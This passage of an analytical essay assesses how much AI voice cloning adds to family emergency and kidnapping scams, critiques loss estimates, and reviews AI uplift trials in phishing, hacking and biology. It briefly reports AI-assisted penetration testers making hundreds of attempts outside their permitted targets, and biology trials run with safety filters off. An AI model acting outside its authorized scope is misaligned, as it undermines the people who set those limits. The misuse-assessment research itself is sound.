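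The way people report crime can change far more than crime itself does. The FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report* lists 8,369 complaints about phishing and spoofing from people over 60 in 2022, and 2,856 in 2023. IC3 then counted 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The count fell by about two-thirds in 2023 and rose about eightfold in 2024. A new complaint form or a new way of sorting complaints is a much likelier cause than a change in how many fake messages criminals sent to older Americans.

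Age is another example, and it affects every statistic about older victims. Many people who complain to IC3 don't give their age, and the number who do has grown quickly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | About 880,000 | 859,532 | 1,008,597 |
| Share that gave an age | 48% | 63% | 78% |
| Complaints from people aged about 60 and over | 101,068 | 147,127 | 201,266 |

Most of the apparent doubling in complaints from older people between 2023 and 2025 could come from more complainants giving their age. If only 48% had done so in 2025, as in 2023, and the mix of ages had been the same, IC3 would have counted about 123,000 older complainants, an increase of 21%. The grandparent scam figures for 2021 and 2022 probably also miss many victims who didn't give an age, which would make later losses look higher by comparison.

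Call blocking has the opposite effect. If phone companies stop more calls, or more people send unknown numbers to voicemail, fewer calls get through, and losses could stay level even as each answered call becomes more dangerous.

New ways to pay also raise losses without making a voice more convincing. Reported losses by bank transfer grew from $1.5 billion in 2022 to $2 billion in 2024, according to AARP and Military Consumer, a government site for service members. Among victims in Gallup's survey who sent money themselves, 42% used a payment app.

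### Comparison with a fraud that needs no familiar voice

Some of these changes affect all fraud, so researchers can partly correct for them by comparing family emergency scams with scams in which the caller pretends to be a tax official. Cloning a real official's voice wouldn't help that caller, because victims don't know what the official sounds like.

Suppose losses to family scams rise by 60% and losses to the comparison fraud rise by 40%. Family scam losses are then about 14% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as the comparison fraud (1.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.14). If they started at $10 million, they would have reached $14 million at that rate but actually reached $16 million, so the estimated uplift is $2 million. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

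The estimate is right only if four assumptions hold. The first is that the two frauds would have grown at the same rate without cloning. The second is that publicity and changes in reporting affected both equally. The third is that criminals didn't switch from one to the other. A caller who stopped posing as a tax official and started imitating grandchildren would lower one figure and raise the other. The fourth is that if AI helped the comparison fraud at all, it helped family scams in the same way.

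The last assumption is almost certainly false if the aim is to measure everything AI adds. A fake official can use a language model to write or translate his script. If that raises both kinds of fraud by 10%, the comparison cancels out the increase. This design can therefore measure only the effect of the familiar voice.

IC3's figures are good enough to try the method. The table uses a figure of 85% for the rise in family emergency losses from 2024 to 2025. It compares this with the growth in losses from three frauds in which a familiar voice is no use to the scammer, and with the growth in all reported losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) gives the same growth rates as the table for government impersonation and tech support fraud.

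| Comparison | Growth in its losses, 2024–2025 | Relative change in family emergency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 97% | −6% |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud | 90% | −3% |
| Tech support fraud | 46% | +27% |
| All losses reported to IC3 | 26% | +47% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on which type of fraud is used for comparison. Someone who picked government impersonation would conclude that cloned voices had no effect on losses, while someone who picked tech support fraud would conclude that cloned voices had raised losses by a quarter. There is no strong reason to prefer either comparison.

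A better test is to apply the method to 2021 and 2022, before cheap cloning services had spread. Between those years, older people's losses to government impersonation rose from $69 million to $137 million, while their losses to grandparent scams fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million. The method gives a relative change of −70%, but the true effect of cloning was about zero. With errors that large, the method can't detect an effect of 10% or 20% a few years later.

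The comparison might work better with a longer data series, complaint counts instead of dollars, and several comparison frauds that had grown at about the same rate as family scams for years before 2023. American data on family scams are probably too sparse even for this version.

### Microsoft's analysis of 531,000 reports

In a study dated December 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analyzed 531,000 reports to AARP's fraud helpline and Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's site for consumer reports. According to AARP, scams that victims identified as involving AI became 20 times as common from 2023 to 2025. Lisa Reppell, a co-author of the study, said the increase lines up with the arrival of AI.

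The increase is in gross AI-linked reports, so it depends on how readily victims suspect AI as well as how often criminals use it. If victims became ten times as likely to suspect AI in the same calls, and criminals' actual use of AI only doubled, these reports would rise 20-fold.

A 20-fold increase can also start from a very small share. If the share of reports mentioning AI rose from 0.1% to 2%, then 98% of reports in 2025 still didn't mention it. The multiple alone doesn't show how many people lost money, or how many would have lost it without AI.

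In the study, half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved an impostor. About 20,400 of those reports concerned fake businesses or government agencies, and only 700 concerned a fake relative. Even if all 700 of those scams used a cloned voice, they would make up about 3% of the impostor reports. Cloning may also help criminals imitate a company's chief executive, but most impostors pretend to be someone whose voice the victim has never heard.

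The 700 reports also show that IC3 misses many cases. AARP's helpline alone heard from about twice as many targets of family impersonation in 2025 as the 357 people who complained to IC3 about emergency scams in 2024. The two counts differ in year and definition, and some people who called AARP had probably lost nothing, but the true number could plausibly be three or four times IC3's count.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

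In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that AI-enabled crime cost the United States $6.3 billion in 2025. It multiplied the $893 million in losses that IC3 labeled as AI-related by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement.

The result is an estimate of gross harm, and it assumes that unreported cases are like the reported ones. If AI doubled the success of these scams, half of the $6.3 billion would be uplift, and if it raised their success by 10%, about $570 million would be. The group's calculation doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

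The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives $148.2 billion as the total cost of online scams and crimes, then states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". But the $148.2 billion is IC3's total of $20.9 billion multiplied by 7.1, and IC3's total already includes the AI-labeled losses, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion. A reader could easily conclude that Americans would have lost $6.3 billion less without AI.

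The multiplier comes from the share of victims who report, but the Consumer Federation applies it to dollars lost, and people who lose more are more likely to report. Gallup asked 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025 and found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those from $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more.

Suppose 100 people lose $100 each and 3 of them report it, while 10 people lose $10,000 each and 2 of them report it. The reported losses add up to $20,300. Since 5 of the 110 victims reported, a flat multiplier would be 22, which gives an estimated loss of about $447,000, while the true loss is $110,000. IC3's AI-labeled losses are mostly from investment fraud, where victims can lose their life savings, so a multiplier of 7.1 may well be too high for those losses.

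The estimate could also be too low. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and someone who tells the local police doesn't necessarily tell the FBI. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 18% of scams to state or local police but only 7% to federal law enforcement. The Consumer Federation calls its choice conservative because other studies found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25. The FTC estimated that older adults may have lost as much as $81.5 billion in 2024, about 34 times what they reported, according to the Senate Aging Committee.

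Gallup's survey offers a check because it didn't start from complaints. It estimated that individuals lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, less than half of the Consumer Federation's total. But the Consumer Federation includes crimes against businesses, and Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household. Without business email fraud, IC3's figure for online fraud is $14.7 billion, and Gallup's estimate is 4.6 times as large. Multiplying the $893 million by 4.6 would give $4.1 billion instead of $6.3 billion, which would still be gross harm.

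Scams involving supposed relatives account for very little of either figure. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams. Applying the Consumer Federation's multiplier would raise that to $36 million.

### Designs that could measure the effect

Better estimates need evidence about individual calls or about places where voice cloning arrived at different times. Each possible design can measure only part of the formula.

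Researchers could survey a random sample of people about recent extortion calls, including calls that failed, and test any recordings for signs of a cloned voice. This would give s for the recorded calls and the payment rates for calls with and without a clone. It wouldn't give k, because callers choose which families to research and imitate.

Researchers would also have to survey about half a million adults to find 500 who had lost money to a scam involving a fake relative. In Gallup's sample, 6% of adults, or about 310 people, had lost money to a scam in 2025. If one scam in 60 involves a fake relative, roughly the share in AARP's helpline reports, only about five of those 310 lost money that way. Recruiting through helplines would cost much less but would bring back the bias toward people who took the call seriously.

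Few people record their calls, and some American states forbid recording without the other person's consent. Researchers would also be asking parents to hand over a recording of a distressing call, and perhaps to listen to it again. Researchers should at least let victims take part without replaying the call.

**Interviews with offenders.** Only the callers know whether they would have made the same call without a voice clone, how long the research took, and which crime they gave up to make these calls. Interviews are therefore the best way to learn about n and movement from other crimes. The prisoners in Mexico City would be obvious people to ask.

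Callers who agree to talk to researchers are mostly people who got caught, and they may exaggerate their skill or hide crimes they haven't been charged with. A prisoner may also think that refusing will count against him, so researchers need to make clear that his choice won't affect his sentence. They would also have to publish the results without giving instructions for extortion.

Listening in on scammers' calls avoids some of these problems. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice security company Pindrop, told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call center for years. In 2024, AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees. Victims' accounts rarely provide such direct evidence that criminals adopted AI voices. But no victim knew the employees who were replaced, so the software may have made each call cheaper without making any call more persuasive.

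An experiment with simulated calls could measure k directly. Volunteers would agree that they may get a test call at some point in the next few months, and their relatives would agree to have their voices cloned. The researchers would then randomly choose which volunteers hear a relative's cloned voice and which hear a stranger's. Random assignment should make the two groups alike except for the voice they hear.

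Experiments on phishing emails show how much the choice of comparison matters. The Senate Aging Committee cites results in which 54% of people clicked on a link in personalized emails that AI had written without human help, against 12% for generic emails. Emails that human experts had personalized also got 54%. AI therefore raised the click rate 4.5-fold compared with generic emails but added nothing compared with a skilled person, though it presumably saved a great deal of work.

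A test of cloned voices should therefore have four groups:

| | Stranger's voice | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Caller knows nothing about the family | Cold call | Clone alone |
| Caller has researched the family | Research alone | Research and clone |

The most important effect is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row, since real callers who clone a voice have researched the family. The "clone alone" group is artificial, but it would help show whether the voice persuades people by itself.

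Such an experiment is feasible if it measures whether people believe the call. If 5% of people believe a stranger's voice, as in the illustrative month, and 10% believe a cloned voice, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Payments are much rarer, so researchers would need about 3,300 people in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.7% to 1.4%.

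No review board should let researchers tell a mother that her son is about to lose a finger, even if she signed a consent form months earlier. In a milder test, the supposed son could say that he has lost his phone and ask her to call him back on a new number, and the researchers would explain everything moments later. Volunteers would be calmer and more suspicious than real victims, so the share who believed the call would be too low to apply to real calls. The ratio between the groups might apply better, but fear could change that too.

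**The spread of cloning by language.** Suppose cloning software worked well in English a year or two before it worked well in some smaller languages. If losses to family scams rose first among English speakers and later among speakers of those languages, in each case soon after good clones became available, the pattern would be hard to explain without cloning. This comparison could measure the whole effect of cloning, including changes in the number of calls. It needs only existing records, so nobody has to receive a frightening call.

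The method needs consistent crime records in each language, which Mexico and Japan have and most countries don't. It also assumes that callers stay with one language. If a bilingual prisoner switched from Spanish to English because the English clones were better, losses would fall in one language and rise in the other, and the method would count him twice. Because the software improved gradually, researchers would have to choose its arrival dates before looking at the crime figures, or they could pick dates that fit the figures. Translation tools were also improving in the same languages at about the same time, so their effect would be hard to separate from that of the clones.

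Simulated calls and offender interviews are probably the best combination. Researchers can use simulated calls to estimate how much a cloned voice changes people's belief in an otherwise identical call, and interviews to learn how callers spend their time.

### A worked range

Until someone runs these studies, any estimate of the uplift will depend on assumed values for the most important inputs. The table gives one such estimate for American family emergency scams in 2025, starting from the $5 million in reported losses.

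The low multiplier for unreported losses is 5, because Gallup found that victims report about 20% of losses of $2,000 or more, and the average loss to an emergency scam is in that range. The middle multiplier is the Consumer Federation's 7.1, and the high one is its upper figure of 25. The values for cloning itself are guesses, spread widely enough that most informed people would place the truth between them.

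| | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $5m | $5m | $5m | Measured, though IC3 doesn't state which cases it counts |
| Multiplier for unreported losses | 5 | 7.1 | 25 | Measured for other frauds, assumed to apply here |
| Share of calls with a clone (s) | 5% | 25% | 75% | Assumed |
| Effect on payment rate (k) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 | Assumed |
| Change in number of calls (n) | None | None | +20% | Assumed |
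| Change in average payment (m) | None | None | None | Assumed |
| Total losses | $25m | $36m | $125m | Calculated |
| Rise caused by cloning | 0.5% | 12.5% | 200% | Calculated |
| **Marginal uplift** | **$0.1m** | **$3.9m** | **$83m** | Calculated |

Multiplying total losses by the percentage rise overstates the uplift, because the total already includes the uplift. In the middle column, the total of $35.5 million is 112.5% of what victims would have lost without cloning, so the baseline is $31.6 million and the uplift is $3.9 million.

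The high estimate is more than 600 times the low one. Better figures on reporting would narrow that range only fivefold, while the guesses about cloning account for a factor of more than 130. A good experiment on k would therefore help more than another survey of how many victims contact the FBI.

The earlier IC3 figures make the high estimate hard to accept. If cloning had tripled losses, victims would have reported only about $1.7 million in 2025 without it, yet older victims alone reported $6.5 million in 2021 and $3.8 million in 2022. The middle estimate implies $4.4 million without cloning, which is consistent with the earlier figures, but so are the low estimate and an uplift of zero.

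The American figures support an even smaller estimate for virtual kidnapping alone. IC3's AI-labeled extortion losses were $2.9 million in 2025. With k = 1.5, a third of that, or about $1 million, would be uplift if every complaint were a virtual kidnapping with a cloned voice, but most surely weren't. In Mexico, the middle assumptions would add 12.5% to the estimated 5,000 to 75,000 payments a year before cloning, or roughly 600 to 9,400 more payments a year. Mexico's crime survey couldn't detect a rise of that size.

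## What this case teaches about assessing other AI misuse

Estimates of how much cloned voices added to losses from American family emergency scams in 2025 range from $0.1 million to $83 million. The range is this wide even though phone extortion is old, common and simple, which should make it one of the easier kinds of AI misuse to assess. The reasons for the uncertainty probably apply to other crimes too. A better tool adds little harm when a different step is what limits offenders. A baseline is hard to establish once the tool has spread, victims often can't tell whether anyone used AI, and a large gain for a few offenders may not show up in an average.

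Recent controlled trials of AI assistance in phishing, laboratory biology and hacking make it possible to check these claims outside phone crime. In such trials, "uplift" usually means a change in what people can do with AI, not extra harm to victims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

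### When another step is the bottleneck

A cloned voice adds nothing to a ransom call if the parent would have believed a stranger's scream, or if the caller has nobody to collect the money. AI's contribution to phishing emails is limited in a similar way.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. A researcher wrote personal emails to 100 randomly chosen people who had public information online, spending seven minutes on each. Software searched the web for information about 3,310 others, and AI models used the results to write each of them a personal email. The remaining staff got a generic email written by either a person or AI.

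| Email | People | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. Counting only delivered emails would raise it to 10.4%.)

AI didn't improve the generic email, probably because criminals could already write a plausible paragraph or copy one. Personalized emails worked much better, and the ones a researcher wrote got more than twice the click rate of the ones AI wrote. But at seven minutes each, one person would need 386 hours to write to 3,310 people, while the AI emails cost about $0.03 each. The main constraint was the time it took to personalize an email, much as the need for research limits a caller who wants to clone a child's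 voice.

AI did better in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), the phishing experiment that the Senate Aging Committee cites. AI-written emails matched those of human experts and got only slightly more clicks with human help. That experiment had only 101 participants, but the university's test was also limited, with only one human writer and models small enough to run on the researchers' own machines.

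In biology, the gap between a capable tool and a finished result was wider. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

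Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few finished that this is weak evidence either way. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before getting stuck.

Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong's participants had used many of the same models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, including three in real laboratories, with 8, 10 and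 153 participants, that found no significant gain.

Manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, turned out to be only part of the bottleneck in Hong's trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and AI conversations for a task that began with a choice they could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started with a plan that could work, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41%.

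The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a trial today could find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard anyway, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

Bottlenecks can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as when payment apps made ransoms easier to collect. An assessment that finds little uplift because of a bottleneck is valid only while the bottleneck lasts.

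### Baselines that disappear

Nobody counted virtual kidnapping calls in the United States before voice cloning, and no later study can recover the number. Hacking may also end up without a count from before attackers used AI.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, had 40 people attempt penetration testing, breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding assistant. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. Those with AI scored an average of 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, against 26.75 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with three without it.

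The trial has a clear baseline because the researchers forbade half the participants to use AI. But in their survey of 167 people with penetration testing experience, 95% had used AI tools for that work in the past year. In a few years, it may be hard to find skilled testers who are used to working without AI. Taking AI away from people who depend on it would then exaggerate how much it had added to the way they worked before they adopted it.

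Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a measured baseline. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results of Hong's trial. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

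Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that one of the trial's main benefits was measuring what novices can do without AI, since people had disagreed about it so much. Later trials can use that measurement for comparison. The measurement of what novices can do with AI goes out of date faster. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, warns against treating one measurement as a general baseline when the systems change so quickly.

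Even a baseline measured at the same time can mislead if it comes from different people. Most of the generic emails at the German university went to staff with no public information online, because the software couldn't personalize emails to them. So Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Click rates in the six groups of about 100 ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with a simple average of 5.9%. Compared with that average, AI personalization raised the click rate about 1.7-fold.

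BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, gives the increase as 2.4-fold, which matches a comparison with all the generic emails written by a person. Compared with the researcher's personal emails, AI lowered the click rate by more than half. The 1.7 figure is rough because the control groups were small, but it is the best estimate of what a personal AI email adds for the same kind of person. A study of cloned voices would need the same correction for research on the family.

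### Who can see that AI was used

Parents who hear a scream on the phone can't tell what produced it, and people who read a message are little better at telling whether AI wrote it. The email security company Paubox (2026) describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University in which 25 volunteers read personalized text messages, half of them written by GPT-4. They identified the AI messages about as often as they would have by guessing. In the study by Gressel and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model also took it for a human, and a real victim in their position would have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint.

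Phishing has one advantage for investigators, because the full text of an email survives. A security company can examine millions of messages without asking victims what they noticed. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026), AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the phishing attacks that one such company observed for most of 2025, then rose 14-fold late in the year.

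That figure measures how much AI is used, not how much it adds. At the German university, people clicked on the generic AI email about as often as on the one written by a person, so switching to AI to write generic emails wouldn't necessarily produce more victims.

A company that finds intruders in its network can see what they took, but usually not whether they got advice from an AI model. AI developers can watch for misuse of their own services, but they can't monitor a downloaded model running on an attacker's own computer. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* draws on developers' investigations to conclude that criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI in cyberattacks. It treats the effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain because causation is hard to establish.

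Even people who use AI can misjudge how much it helps. In Hong's trial, participants with AI thought it less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. So an offender's account of how he used AI is good evidence about his methods, but weaker evidence about what he could have done without it.

### What an average hides

The English-language calls in Operation Hotel Tango began with a few prisoners who spoke English well enough to threaten Americans. Anyone who averaged the effect of this skill over every prisoner with a smuggled phone would have found a small change and missed a large new group of victims.

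In the hacking trial, AI seems to have helped ordinary testers more than the very best. The person with AI outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest score was 158 without AI and 135 with it.

Actions outside the permitted targets were much more concentrated. The participants with AI made 505 such attempts, compared with eight by those without it. They averaged 25 each, but the median was 5.5, and four people accounted for 87% of the total. They were authorized testers whose AI assistants carried out much of the work, so their behavior isn't a measure of crime. It does show that an average can hide how few people account for most of the attempts.

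In biology, Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of participants who gained more from AI than others. They found none, but they could check only one task. A trial of that size could easily miss a rare but important gain. If AI enabled one in every 100 novices to succeed who would otherwise have failed, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such novice. Even in a huge trial, the success rate would rise by only one percentage point.

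Such a small group of successful new offenders might not matter much for a crime that brings in $1,500 a time, but even one might matter for an attack that could start an epidemic. The people who gain most may not be novices, and Righetti wants researchers to begin designing trials with teams of experts, though such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

### Frequent crimes and rare catastrophes

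These fields differ in how much anyone can learn by counting real cases.

| | Phone extortion | Phishing | Hacking | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Perhaps 0.5 to 1.5 million virtual kidnapping calls a year in Mexico before cloning | Security companies see millions of emails | Common, though victims miss or conceal many attacks | Extremely rare |
| Severity of one event | Often $1,000 to $2,000 if the family pays, plus lasting fear for some | Usually nothing, occasionally a major breach | From a nuisance to the failure of an essential service | Possibly 100,000 deaths or more |
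| Known baseline | Rough in Mexico, very poor in the United States | Good where employers run regular tests | Some for authorized testers, little for criminals | One measured rate for novices in a laboratory, almost nothing for real attacks |
| What a trial can measure | Whether people believe a call | Whether people click | How far testers get into a network | Whether people complete harmless laboratory tasks |
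| Distance from harm | Short, since a believer only has to pay | Moderate, since a click isn't yet a loss | Moderate, since access isn't yet damage | Long, since an attacker also needs the intent, the materials and a way to cause an outbreak |

Frequent crimes allow statistics from the field, which can miss a small effect, as Mexico's survey would, but probably not a very large one.

Even a doubling in the risk of a rare catastrophe could go undetected for a lifetime. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when forecasters assumed that 25% of novices in a new laboratory trial would succeed with AI and 5% without it.

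If those were the yearly risks, the chance of ten years without such an outbreak would be 97% at the lower risk and 93% at the higher one. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence of which was right. But if the outbreak killed 100,000 people, the higher risk would mean 400 more expected deaths a year.

So researchers have to use proxies, which are things they can measure now that should be related to the harm. The forecasters turned a fivefold gain in the laboratory into roughly a twofold gain in risk. They based this on a reasonable but unmeasured judgment about how much else an attack requires, and the same group had overestimated how many people would succeed with AI by a factor of about five.

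Testing a model alone costs less than testing people who use it, but the results can overstate or understate what those people can do. In Zhang's study, models alone often beat the novices using them. In the hacking trial, the AI system alone scored 76, above the average for people using it, but it never got into the internal network, while most of those people did.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of another proxy, in which the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. How well such scores predict real laboratory work is still an open question. *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026) announced a grant to investigate it.

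Forecasts are useful if events can prove them wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine such predictions about how a first major attack might happen, but they can't be tested unless the attack everybody wants to prevent takes place.

### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

One side of the policy debate wants evidence that a tool adds harm before anyone restricts it. That requires a comparison like the one in Kapoor and colleagues' framework. Phone extortion shows why the comparison matters. A legislator who relied on the $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled crime could restrict a tool that had added only a small part of that sum, and leave honest users worse off.

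Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes a more permissive position. He told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI, according to *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026). This argument can hold even if AI adds some harm, as long as the benefits are worth it.

Developers also use marginal comparisons to judge their own releases. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helps a novice plan biological work more than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The participants did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the study isn't statistically significant. It treated the results as one input among several, which is about as much weight as they justify. Even Hong's trial, with 153 people, had only about a 36% chance of detecting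 a doubling of the odds of success, so a small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none.

Others think that waiting is unsafe because AI capability grows faster than the evidence. A United Nations panel gave a similar warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. His team's trial took four people more than a year to set up and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it ran.

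Righetti still wants policy to rest on evidence. He proposes quick tests for every release, with a large trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests are reliable. Companies would build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop. He makes an exception for irreversible releases, such as downloadable models.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this conflict the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. It finds many documented cases of AI use in scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

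How long it is reasonable to wait for evidence depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime. The middle estimate of losses from cloned voices in American family emergency scams was $3.9 million a year, so during a two-year wait for a good experiment, victims would lose about $8 million and suffer a great deal of fear. That harm matters, but a government could recover from acting too soon or too late. With a biological attack, the first clear evidence from the field could be the disaster itself, in which case a government that required such evidence before acting would be too late to prevent it.

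Proxies don't justify every restriction either. Experts overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help novices, so a rule that relied on their predictions would have been based on an error, even if those predictions eventually prove right for newer models. In hacking, the people who repair systems use the same assistance as attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that refusing all such requests can hamper defenders. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when the possible harm is catastrophic or the release can't be reversed, and when the restriction would be easy to lift.

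Some defenses can help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so people can adopt them without first settling how much AI adds. For example, a family can check on the relative a caller claims to have kidnapped, and a developer can repair a software flaw before attackers exploit it.

### Questions for a misuse assessment

1. Which step limits the harm now, and does the tool change that step? Voice cloning can imitate a daughter, but it can't pick up the ransom.
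2. How much harm did offenders do without the tool, and did anyone measure it in time? The FBI published no yearly count of virtual kidnappings, so the American baseline could be wrong by a factor of ten.
3. What does each rate count? The payment rate for one illustrative month of calls ranged from 0.23% to 14%, depending on where the counting started.
4. How does anyone know that the offender used AI? Parents sincerely recognized their children in stock recordings years before cloning was common.
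5. What would the offender have done otherwise? A caller who spends a day researching one family isn't phoning a hundred others, and he may have given up another fraud to do it.
6. Could a few offenders gain far more than the average? A handful of English-speaking prisoners opened up a whole country to these calls.
7. How far is the measured result from the harm? Listeners who mistake a clone for the real speaker haven't paid anyone a ransom.
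8. How large would the effect have to be before the available data showed it, and how much damage would it have done by then? In Mexico, 20% more virtual kidnapping calls could mean as many as 300,000 more a year without a visible change in the survey.
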